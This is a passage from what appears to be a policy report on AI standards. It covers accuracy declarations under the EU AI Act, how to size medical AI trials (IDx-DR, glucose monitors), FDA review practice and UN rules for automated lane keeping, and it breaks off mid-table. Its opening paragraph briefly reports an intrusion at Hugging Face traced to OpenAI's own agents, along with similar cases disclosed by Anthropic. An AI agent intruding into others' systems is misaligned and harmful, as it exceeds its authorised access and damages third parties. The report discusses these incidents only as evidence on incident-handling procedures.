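A stronger reply from defenders of process requirements is that monitoring and reporting procedures helped the companies find and disclose these incidents. A management system ought to be good at handling incidents. But this reply needs evidence that the procedures made the difference, and the timing supports it only partly. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 and coverage in *Fortune*, the intrusion at Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI traced it to its own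 agents on 20 July. Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported that they dated back to April. Procedures that took months may have worked eventually, but they would not have limited the damage at the time.

An open letter to EU leaders, also summarised by Uuk, argues that the most demanding duties in Europe's frontier AI rules rest on what providers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit wouldn't provide that verification, since auditors can confirm that an evaluation took place without repeating it. Auditors could still investigate how the management system handled the incidents. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets a certifier audit a client at short notice, and under ISO/IEC 42006 the audit team should be able to trace an incident to its organisational cause. A buyer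 who receives a certificate from either company can ask whether the certifier carried out such an audit and what it found.

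## Requiring measurement and declaration without a pass threshold

A declaration requirement gives buyers the test result itself, unlike an audit of a management system. Buyers or their regulators then decide what level to accept, but they can do this only if the published figures are comparable and easy to understand.

### What the AI Act makes providers declare

Article 15(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to state its "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. Article 15(1) also requires the system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, so a provider can't comply merely by disclosing, for example, that its model misses half of all strokes.

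Other provisions specify some of what providers must declare. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must give the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with known circumstances that may change it. The technical documentation kept for authorities must cover accuracy for specific groups of people as well as overall. Under Recital 74, providers should avoid misleading statements. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), combines these provisions and also recommends checking statistical significance.

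None of these provisions specifies a method of measurement. The provider of model A could declare the share of blockages that its model flags, and the provider of model B could declare the share of all scans that its model classifies correctly. Both would have declared an accuracy metric, but a hospital couldn't compare the two figures.

Section 2.6 of the European Commission's standardisation request only partly closes this gap. The standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" accuracy metrics and levels, with regard to the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. "Accuracy" here means the system's ability to perform its task, which statistical accuracy (the share of answers that are correct) is only one way to measure. Providers "select" the metric, so the choice remains theirs. But the section also asks for metrics and "suitably defined levels" specific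 to certain systems "where justified", so the committee could write an annex that gives every stroke product the same test.

The request ties section 2.6 to Article 15(3), although the section also mentions "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy". This matters because each harmonised standard must contain an annex that matches its clauses to the law. If the accuracy standard covers only Article 15(3), a provider that follows it will be presumed to have made a proper declaration, but will still have to show by other means that the declared level is appropriate.

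### The accuracy and robustness drafts

JTC 21 is writing its accuracy requirements in the AI trustworthiness framework series, prEN 18229. The committee renumbered the parts during 2026, so what "Part 2" refers to depends on the date of the source. According to ETUC, Part 2 covered both accuracy and robustness in February. By July, Portail Qualité listed Part 2 as transparency and listed no part on accuracy. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5, with both projects starting on 4 August.

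| Subject | Part in February 2026 | Part since the change | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 1 | 1 | Public enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | 1 | 3 | In development |
| Accuracy | 2 | 4 | Project opened on 4 August 2026, with no draft listed at that point |
| Robustness | 2 | 5 | Project opened on 4 August 2026, with no draft listed at that point |

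AESIA's guide still uses the old number for accuracy. DIN's entry for Part 2 combines the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a summary about transparency.

The committee can build on the joint accuracy and robustness draft, since the working group had dealt with the last objections to it by the end of January. But the new parts are well behind schedule. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* forecasts publication of the logging part on 30 May 2027, three months after the Commission's request expires. An accuracy standard could easily be published only shortly before Article 15 starts to apply in December 2027, and providers will have to make the declaration even if the standard is never published.

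Part 4 will contain "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" and is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, expect such a standard to support procedural compliance and leave the hard choices to providers, including which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. A declaration requirement can settle the first three and leave the threshold open. A standard that only required providers to document all four would be a process requirement, even if providers had to report a number.

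Robustness is harder to declare. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but a single figure for resilience means little unless the provider states which result should stay stable and under what disturbance. For example, a provider could report that the share of blockages its system flags falls from 90% to 84% when the patient moves during the scan. Unless the standard lists the disturbances, each provider can choose ones that its model handles well.

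### What a declaration has to fix

A reader can use a declared figure only if the declaration also specifies eight other things. The example uses invented numbers for the stroke software.

| Item | Example | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Flag suspected blockages of a large vessel on CT scans | Whether the figure includes smaller vessels, which are harder to see |
| Population | Adults with a suspected stroke, of whom 10% had a blockage | How many alerts will be real |
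| Data | Scans from 12 hospitals that supplied no training data, labelled by two neuro-radiologists | Whether the model had already seen the scans |
| Metric | Share of blockages flagged, and share of clear scans left unflagged | Whether one kind of error is hidden |
| Sample size | 300 scans with a blockage and 2,700 without | How much luck could have affected the result |
| Uncertainty | 90% flagged, with a 95% interval of 86 to 93% | Whether a rival's higher figure is a real difference |
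| Test conditions | Four makes of scanner, blurred scans included, alert setting as delivered | Whether ordinary use will give similar results |
| Model version | Version 3.2, the one on sale | Whether anyone tested the product on offer |

#### Population

*Sensitivity* is the share of blockages that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of clear scans that it leaves unflagged. As with the two hospitals compared earlier, the share of alerts that are right also depends on *prevalence*, the share of scans that show a blockage:

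share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose that both sensitivity and specificity are 90%, and that the model reads 10,000 scans.

| | Half of scans show a blockage | 2% of scans show a blockage |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a blockage | 5,000 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 4,500 | 180 |
| False alerts | 500 | 980 |
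| Alerts that are right | 90% | 15.5% |
| All scans classified correctly | 90% | 90% |
| All scans classified correctly by a program that never sends an alert | 50% | 98% |

If only 2% of ordinary scans show a blockage, testers would need 5,000 scans to find 100 blockages, so they have a good reason to use a test set in which half the scans show one. But a provider that tested on such a set and declared that "90% of alerts are correct" would badly mislead a hospital where blockages are rare. A declaration standard could require providers to state the share of correct alerts at several prevalences, and a hospital could then use the figure for the prevalence closest to its own. This works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to another, and they may differ if one hospital sees earlier or milder cases.

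The last row of the table shows how a provider can make a useless product look good. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer app advertised with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always reported healthy skin could score about as well. The app's figure may be true, but statistical accuracy counts a missed cancer the same as a harmless mole flagged by mistake, and it depends mostly on the results for healthy people because they far outnumber patients.

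#### Sample size and uncertainty

A model that flags 90 of 100 blockages has an observed sensitivity of 90%. In a different 100 patients with blockages, it might have flagged 86 or 93. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. For 90 out of 100 the interval is roughly 83 to 94%, and for 900 out of 1,000 it is 88 to 92%, about a third as wide.

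The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many blockages the test includes, so a test on 5,000 scans can still be small if few of them show one. The method of calculation also makes a small difference, so a standard should name one. The figures above come from the Wilson method, while the so-called exact method gives 82 to 95% for the smaller test.

Suppose a competitor's model flags 85 of 100 blockages, which gives an interval of 77 to 91%. A buyer who picks the 90% product on this evidence may be relying on a difference that arose by chance. If the true values are 90% and 85%, testers need nearly 700 blockages per product for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Small companies will struggle to collect data from that many stroke patients. A shared test set would spread the cost and make the comparison fairer, but someone would have to keep it secret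 so that providers couldn't train on it.

The interval accounts only for sampling variation. It doesn't widen if the neuro-radiologists mislabelled some scans or the provider left out the blurred ones.

### Methods that make results comparable

Standards bodies have started to specify some of the eight items, mainly the metrics and the conduct of tests. The most developed document is ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification on classification, or sorting cases into categories. It defines metrics based on counts of right and wrong answers, covers practices such as keeping test data separate from training data, and describes statistical tests for comparing two models, but it sets no minimum score.

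appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* recommends the document as a good overview of classification measures, and an overview is a fair description of its use here. It gives a provider a common vocabulary, so that two companies that report specificity mean the same thing. It doesn't oblige them both to report specificity. The planned replacement, ISO/IEC 4213, extends the scope to predicting quantities (regression), grouping similar cases (clustering) and recommendation. ISO/IEC 23282, a draft on language systems, goes a little further, since ETUC describes requirements on how to implement each metric and on the technical resources used in the test.

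Testing generative AI is less settled. Singapore proposed a standard for it, ISO/IEC 42119-8, at SC 42's meeting there in April 2026. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), the standard would cover benchmarking, which runs a system on a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. The aim is to let organisations in different countries reproduce and compare results. W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reports that the proposal draws on Singapore's own testing tools, including a starter kit for applications built on language models. The proposal still faces several years of review and voting, and neither article mentions a score that a system would have to reach.

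Benchmark results are much easier to declare than red teaming results. "No successful attack" could mean that ten experts tried for a month or one novice tried for an afternoon. A useful declaration would need to give at least the testers' time, skills, tools and access to the system. Even then, two skilled teams with the same budget might find different faults, so red teaming results may never be as comparable as detection rates.

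In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark questions from its accuracy on the broader class of questions they represent. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions about drug doses correctly, a hospital needs to know how accurate it will be on the questions its own staff will ask. That requires the wider confidence interval that comes from treating the 100 questions as a sample, but model developers often publish only the score.

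#### Relative grades

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chat systems from Poor to Excellent. It sends a system thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy, and counts the responses that break its guidelines. Excellent requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses break the guidelines. The other grades compare the system's rate of violations with that of a reference built from openly available models. A system is Very Good if its rate is less than half the reference's, Good if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's, Fair if it is up to three times, and Poor above that.

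Grading against a reference means that MLCommons doesn't have to decide what rate of bad responses is acceptable, and a buyer can read the grade without training in statistics. But the meaning of the grade depends on the reference. Suppose that 2% of the reference's responses break the guidelines and a company's system has a rate of 2.8%, which earns a Good. If MLCommons later moved to a better reference with a rate of 0.8%, the unchanged system would have three and a half times the reference's rate and would fall to Poor. Replacing the reference is useful because it delays the point at which every model does too well for the test to tell them apart, but it means that a declared grade has to include the benchmark version and the date.

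A relative grade also doesn't measure how good the group is as a whole. If every chat system gave dangerous medical advice equally often, most would be graded Good, however high the rate. To judge whether patients were safe, a regulator would need the underlying rates and some idea of how many people act on the advice.

### Whether anyone uses the figures

The EU already regulates construction products largely through declarations. Under its 2011 regulation, a manufacturer whose product falls under a harmonised standard must issue a *declaration of performance* with results for characteristics such as strength or reaction to fire. The CE mark refers to this declared performance and does not mean that the product suits a particular building. National rules set the required level of performance. Since 2018, for example, England has barred most materials below a certain fire class from the outside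 walls of new high-rise housing.

This arrangement sensibly lets engineers across Europe agree on one fire test while each country decides how much fire risk it will accept and where. AI Act standards could do the same for stroke software by setting a common European test and leaving hospitals or health ministries to write the minimum performance into their contracts. They should avoid one loophole in the regulation, which lets a manufacturer write "no performance determined" for any characteristic that no rule in the country of sale covers. A hiring tool provider with the same option might well use it to avoid reporting the difference in scores between men and women.

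Engineers have reason to read declarations of performance because they need the declared values for calculations and building approval. It is much less clear how many small builders or homeowners read them.

Even professional readers depend on the eight items. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which investigated a London fire that killed 72 people in 2017, criticised the insulation maker Kingspan in its final report of 2024. Kingspan had marketed one of its products for tall buildings based on a 2005 fire test, although the test covered only one wall design and the company had since changed how it made the product. This was a test report used in marketing, not a formal declaration, but an AI provider could easily repeat both errors, since it may replace its model several times a year and leave the old figure in the instructions.

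There is better evidence on how buyers respond to the EU energy label, which grades appliances by efficiency. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, 93% of respondents recognised the label and 79% said that it had influenced a purchase. People tend to overstate such things in surveys, so evidence from shops is more convincing, but it is mixed. Kallbekken, Sælen and Hermansen (2013) tested staff training and a label showing lifetime electricity costs in Norwegian stores. Combining the two reduced average energy use by about 5% among the tumble dryers sold, but had no significant effect on fridge-freezers.

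Readers can also misunderstand a correct figure. Waechter, Sütterlin and Siegrist (2015) found that people relied on the efficiency class and paid too little attention to actual consumption, so a large appliance in a good class could seem to use less electricity than a small one that actually used less. A hospital manager could similarly take "90% sensitivity" to mean that nine in ten alerts are real. "At a hospital like yours, about 15 of every 100 alerts will be real" is harder to misread.

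A badly chosen test can undermine the whole scheme. In 2018, in a case brought by the manufacturer Dyson, the EU's General Court annulled the energy label for vacuum cleaners because the test used machines with an empty dust container. The label compared products fairly, but under conditions that rarely occur in normal use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see a related weakness in machine learning, where most evaluation compares models with one another, while the AI Act concerns how a system performs in its intended use.

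Appliance rules also show that declaration can help regulators set a threshold later. The EU required energy labels on refrigerators from 1995 and banned the least efficient models from 1999, by which time regulators knew how efficient the products on sale were. A few years of comparable figures on stroke software would similarly let a committee see whether a minimum of 90% would exclude one product or most of the market. Labels alone might have had less effect than labels followed by a ban, so the success of appliance policy doesn't clearly show that declaration works without a threshold.

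The strongest objection is that the buyer who reads the declaration may not be the person the product harms. A household that buys an inefficient refrigerator pays the electricity bill itself, whereas an employer that buys a biased hiring tool passes most of the harm on to applicants, who never see the instructions for use. The employer has some reason to care, because it can be liable for discrimination, but it may care more about price. This weakens the case for a declaration requirement on hiring tools unless the figures reach other people. Under Annex VIII of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of such tools must enter their electronic instructions for use in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. Journalists, trade unions and rejected applicants could then look up the gap between men's and women's scores, if the standard required providers to measure it.

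## Setting pass thresholds for medical AI

The FDA often has to judge the first medical AI product of its kind without the years of comparable figures that European regulators had before they banned the least efficient refrigerators. Its 2018 decision on IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease, is a well-documented example of how a regulator and a company can still set a pass threshold.

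### The De Novo route and special controls

US law puts any new type of medical device into class III, the highest-risk class, whatever risk it actually poses. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) explains the usual way to get a device into a lower class. The company makes a *De Novo* request, which asks the FDA to put the device in class I or II, and the agency has 120 days to decide. It chooses class II if the general rules for all devices aren't enough to assure safety and effectiveness, but extra rules for that type of device, called *special controls*, would be.

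Special controls, which the FDA writes after reviewing a single product, also apply to later products of the same type. A competitor can use the shorter 510(k) procedure to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but a device that doesn't comply with the special controls falls into class III.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. The IDx-DR software analyses photographs of the retina taken in a primary care office and reports whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy and should see an eye specialist. No doctor reads the images, so nobody can correct the software on the spot.

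*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study on which the FDA based its decision. The manufacturer paid for the study, but a contractor kept the software locked and denied the company access until the data were final.

1. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Partway through, the sites began to recruit people with poorly controlled blood sugar, to find enough cases.
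2. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the images after four hours of training, and the software gave its answer.
3. A certified photographer then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, on a severity scale that diabetes trials have long used. They didn't know the software's answer.
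4. Statisticians compared the two results for each patient.

The trial plan contained two numbers for each kind of error: a value that the results had to rule out and a higher target.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Value to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Patients planned | 149 with the disease | 682 without |
| Patients analysed | 198 | 621 |
| Correct answers | 173 (87.4%) | 556 (89.5%) |
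| Estimate from the planned statistical model, with 95% interval | 87.2% (81.8 to 91.2%) | 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7%) |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. This is clearly true of specificity, whose whole confidence interval lies above the target. For sensitivity, only the estimate exceeds 85%. The interval reaches down to 81.8%, so the trial showed that the true value is above 75% but not that it is above 85%. Someone who reads "sensitivity of 87.2% (>85%)" could easily think the trial proved that the product reaches 85%.

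The analysis also left out 73 people who had completed the procedures. Forty lacked a full grading from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still high enough to rule out 75%. The other 33 had images that the software rejected as too poor to analyse, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would give a sensitivity of 83%. Leaving out the 33 is defensible, because the instructions tell the doctor to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist.

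#### Where 85% came from

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, attributes the thresholds to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements" rather than to an estimate of how much blindness each level would prevent. Abràmoff and colleagues provide a possible reference point by citing earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes by hand found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged on the same scale. A floor of 75% is just above the best of those results, although neither document gives this as the reason.

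Sample-size calculations support the part about enrolment. To rule out a sensitivity of 75% when the expected sensitivity is 85%, a trial needs 149 patients with the disease for an 85% chance of success, which is the number in the plan. Ruling out 85% with the sensitivity the company observed would have required more than 700 such patients and about 3,000 participants in total.

### How many patients a floor requires

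Suppose a rule requires that the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound for sensitivity exceed 85%, and a product finds 90% of cases in its trial. In the usual approximation, the number of diseased patients needed is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the observed sensitivity (0.90), d is its distance from the floor (0.05) and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. This gives 2.706 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025 = 97.4, so the trial needs about 98 patients with the disease. Healthy patients don't count towards this total.

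The approximation sets the lower bound too high when p is close to 100%. The Wilson method, used earlier for the stroke software confidence intervals, requires 138 patients for the same result. For a product that finds 90 of 100 cases, the lower bound is 85.1% by the approximation and 84.0% by the Wilson method, so whether it passes depends on the formula.

A company also can't know its trial result in advance. If the product's true sensitivity is 90%, about half of trials will give a lower figure, so a company that enrols 98 patients has only about an even chance of passing. The last column of the table shows how many patients it would need for an 80% chance.

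| Floor for the lower bound | Patients needed if the trial finds 90% (usual approximation) | Same, by the Wilson method | Patients needed for an 80% chance of passing if the true value is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 44 | 83 |
| 85% | 98 | 138 | 283 |
| 88% | 609 | 715 | 1,549 |

Raising the floor from 85% to 88% makes the trial more than five times as large. In a population like that of the IDx-DR trial, where about a quarter of patients had the disease, the company would need to enrol about 6,500 people instead of 1,200. A committee that raises the floor this much may exclude a good product whose maker can't afford the trial. It can reduce this risk by collecting a shared test set, or by accepting a lower floor together with a target for the estimate, as in the IDx-DR plan.

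### Three places for the number

The 85% target for IDx-DR was in the sponsor's trial plan. The FDA commented on the plan but set no minimum score in the special controls for retinal software, so a competitor can propose its own. One competing product, AEYE-DS, entered the class by the 510(k) route in November 2022, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The controls require the maker to test sensitivity, specificity and the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, with confidence intervals, and to summarise the results in the labelling. They also require user training and a protocol describing how much the software can change before it might become less safe.

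It matters when a trial plan's pass thresholds were set, as it does for a provider's own risk criteria. The trial of IDx-DR's handheld successor, which *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes as preregistered, began enrolling on 3 March 2023 but went onto the public register on 29 March. The FDA had given input on the endpoints, and nothing suggests that the company changed them, but the public register alone can't prove that it didn't, so an assessor would want the dated protocol.

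Continuous glucose monitors, which aren't AI products, have their numbers in the rule itself. A sensor on the body sends glucose readings to other devices, including pumps that dose insulin automatically. The FDA's order for these monitors has 11 numerical requirements for adults. Three of them apply when the monitor reads below 70 milligrams per decilitre, which is low:

- The share of readings within 15 milligrams of a laboratory measurement must have a lower one-sided 95% bound above 85%.
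- The share within 40 milligrams must have a lower bound above 98%.
- The laboratory value must never be above 180.

The rule allows a fair number of small errors, very few large ones and none that would make a patient with high blood sugar appear to have low blood sugar. Drafters of AI standards could also set separate limits for errors of different severity, which a single accuracy figure can't do. The FDA didn't explain in the order how it derived the figures. The order followed a request from one manufacturer, Dexcom, so the figures may partly reflect what that company's product could do. For children, the rule requires only "similar accuracy", which the FDA judges case by case.

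For software that flags strokes, the pass threshold is set in review practice, because the rule leaves reviewers to judge each device against an earlier one. Reviewers use this power. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA looked at every device it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis, and it had put all the applications on hold, in each case partly because of deficient test methods or results.

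| Where the number is | Example | Can a competitor read it before testing? | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Glucose monitors | Yes | The FDA amends the regulation |
| Review practice | Stroke triage software | Only indirectly, from summaries of cleared devices | With each decision |
| The sponsor's trial plan | IDx-DR | Only if the sponsor publishes it | Each sponsor proposes its own |

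Of the three approaches, a published rule treats competitors most equally, and only it can serve as a pass threshold without a reviewer. Review practice adapts faster, but a device slightly worse than its predecessor can become the comparison for the next one, so standards can slip over time. Frontier AI developers may similarly compare each model with their own last release.

### Why the FDA could agree on numbers

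IDx-DR answers one yes-or-no question. Experts already agreed on how to establish the right answer, and the FDA knew roughly how much harm each kind of error would do. According to the FDA's decision summary, a missed case may delay treatment, but retinopathy usually progresses slowly and a later screening may find it. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that the patient should have every year anyway. A slightly lower target for specificity than for sensitivity is therefore reasonable. The software also flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose retinopathy threatened their sight.

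Copying the number to another product doesn't make these reasons apply to it. A stroke patient can't wait for next year's screening, so an 85% floor that is acceptable for retinopathy might be too low for stroke software if hospital staff relied on it alone.

Generative AI devices, which produce text or images in response to open-ended requests, lack most of these advantages. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on them. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency thinks testing every possible input is impractical. It is considering an approach modelled on the training and assessment of doctors. A device would first take benchmark tests of clinical knowledge, safety and communication, and then the maker would confirm its performance under realistic clinical conditions. The amount of evidence required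 could depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper received more than 500 comments, and that their advice varied widely.

### What a passed trial leaves out

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had found 97% of cases on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points more than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to a more demanding reference standard, novice photographers and a less selected group of patients. A floor of 85% would be much easier to meet on the laboratory dataset than in the clinics. The clinical trial found no significant difference in sensitivity between sites, but with 198 cases spread over ten sites it could have detected only a large one. The FDA limited the authorisation to one model of camera because the result applies only to images like those in the trial.

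Sensitivity also does not measure what happens after an alert. If only half the patients whom IDx-DR flags see a specialist, about 44% of people with the disease reach one, not the 87% it flags. Sensitivity covers only the named disease, too. Six participants with a sign of possible glaucoma, another eye disease, received a negative result, which a patient could wrongly take to mean that their eyes are healthy. The FDA requires the labelling to warn about this.

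Performance can also change after release, when a clinic buys a new camera or its mix of patients changes. The FDA and others call this *drift*, and it is harder to notice than a broken machine. RSNA, a society of radiologists, points out that failures in radiology AI may be silent.

A hypothetical clinic uses retinopathy software on 1,000 patients a year, of whom 240 have the disease. The software's specificity stays at 90%, but its sensitivity falls from 87% to 70%.

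| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 209 | 168 |
| False alerts | 76 | 76 |
| Alerts that are right | 73% | 69% |
| Missed patients | 31 | 72 |

The specialists who examine flagged patients see only a slight drop in the share of alerts that are correct, which could easily be chance. Nobody examines the missed patients, although their number has more than doubled. The clinic could find the problem by having experts grade a random sample of negative results. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about 9 missed cases before the change and 19 after it. A monitoring requirement that doesn't cover negative results can't reliably detect a fall in sensitivity.

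### Monitoring and exemptions in 2025 and 2026

In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers have a "postmarket performance monitoring plan", according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. In autumn 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It acknowledged in its *Request for Public Comment* that companies evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

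Industry groups replied that existing controls were enough. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, they pointed to ISO 13485, the quality management standard for device makers, including its clauses on feedback and complaints. These are process requirements, and they would probably miss the problem in the clinic above, since patients who don't know about a missed diagnosis don't complain about it.

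The FDA has also made it easier to update a cleared device. In August 2025 it published final guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer describes planned changes in advance and the performance the changed device must reach. According to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a Congressional Research Service report for US lawmakers, the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA must agree to the plan beforehand, so the company again proposes the threshold and a reviewer accepts it.

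In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions. According to Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* (2026), a program that recommends a single treatment can now avoid review if no other treatment is clinically appropriate, as can some programs that calculate risk scores. The exemption still doesn't cover software that relies on data with no established relevance to the diagnosis.

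The agency refused to go as far for radiology. In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked it to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review, including the triage software that flags strokes. Only manufacturers with at least one earlier clearance would have qualified, and they would still have had to meet the special controls, run a quality management system and follow a monitoring plan. In effect, the petition would have replaced the reviewer's judgement of results with process requirements, and each company would have decided what level of performance was good enough for its triage software.

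The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, the agency said that an earlier clearance doesn't show that a company is proficient in developing the next device, and that the petition gave it no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan. It also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice errors. After a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a correct alert from a false one without a biopsy. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026), Harrison.ai said that it had never meant to reduce safeguards and that slower access to new products harms American patients. The harm from delay is real, but the company's proposal depended on monitoring that most hospitals can't yet do.

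The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) says that providers receive no dedicated payment for checking that AI devices work, and that small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. If the FDA granted the exemption sought in the petition, the college wanted it to require participation in an independent national registry that compares each site's results with national figures and breaks them down by type of patient and equipment. The college runs such a registry, so it has an interest in the idea, but a registry could still reveal that one hospital's results had fallen behind the others', which a hospital can't see on its own.

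The FDA has since reopened the question for generative devices and is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Yet four months earlier it had refused the radiology exemption partly because of the limits of monitoring, as Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reported. The two positions are compatible only if manufacturers of generative devices have to look for errors that nobody reports.

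## Setting pass thresholds for automated driving

Two things made it easier for regulators to set numerical limits for self-driving cars. People usually notice car crashes, and most countries count the serious ones, whereas a missed diagnosis can go unnoticed for years. Courts and driving examiners also have long experience of judging how people drive.

UN Regulation No. 157 contains the most detailed of these limits. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without further input from the driver, on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty list. A manufacturer needs *type approval*, in which a national authority has a representative vehicle checked and then approves the whole type. The first version capped the speed at 60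 km/h. Since January 2023 the cap has been 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes on their own to stop safely.

### The duty to avoid preventable crashes

Under the text in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex describes three situations in which a crash may be hard to prevent:

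- In a *cut-in*, another vehicle suddenly merges in front.
- In a *cut-out*, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, which may reveal a stopped car.
- In a *deceleration*, the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

The annex defines a preventable crash as one that a "competent and careful" human driver would avoid, and provides two computer models of that driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a Joint Research Centre publication, explains that the models identify the scenarios in which a system should avoid an accident.

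| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| When the driver notices a cut-in | 0.4 seconds after the other car has drifted 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane | As soon as the other car's path and speed make a collision possible |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Braking | Builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² | In proportion to the danger, up to 6 m/s² |

The second model calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. The first is above zero when the gap would be too short if the other car braked to a stop, and the second is above zero when the gap is too short at the cars' present speeds. If only the first score is above zero, the driver brakes at up to 4 m/s². If the second score is 0.5, the driver brakes at 5 m/s².

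The models are guidance, but for the most common cases the regulation also sets binding limits, which can be stricter than the first model. At 60 km/h, for example, the system must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the car in front and must not hit it even if that car brakes as hard as it can. A car braking at 1 g from that speed stops within about 14 metres, so the system has about 41 metres in which to stop. The driver in the first model needs about 42 metres and would hit the car.

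### One cut-in with numbers

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car in the next lane, travelling at 40 km/h, moves over at 1 metre per second. The automated car is closing at 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. The regulation measures the gap when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. With a lane 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide, that happens after 1.15 seconds.

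The system must avoid the collision if, at that moment,

time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

The first term is the distance needed to lose the closing speed when braking at 6 m/s², divided by the closing speed to give a time. The second allows for a delay before braking. Here the limit is 5.56 ÷ 12 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. The duty applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, as it has here.

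The first model's driver starts braking about 0.4 seconds after the point of measurement and needs a gap of 5.7 metres. The second model's driver reacts to the start of the sideways movement and is already braking about 0.4 seconds before the point of measurement.

| Gap at the point of measurement, if the automated car holds its speed | 4 metres | 5 metres | 6 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding formula | No duty to avoid | Must avoid | Must avoid |
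| First model's driver | Crashes | Crashes at about 11 km/h | Avoids |
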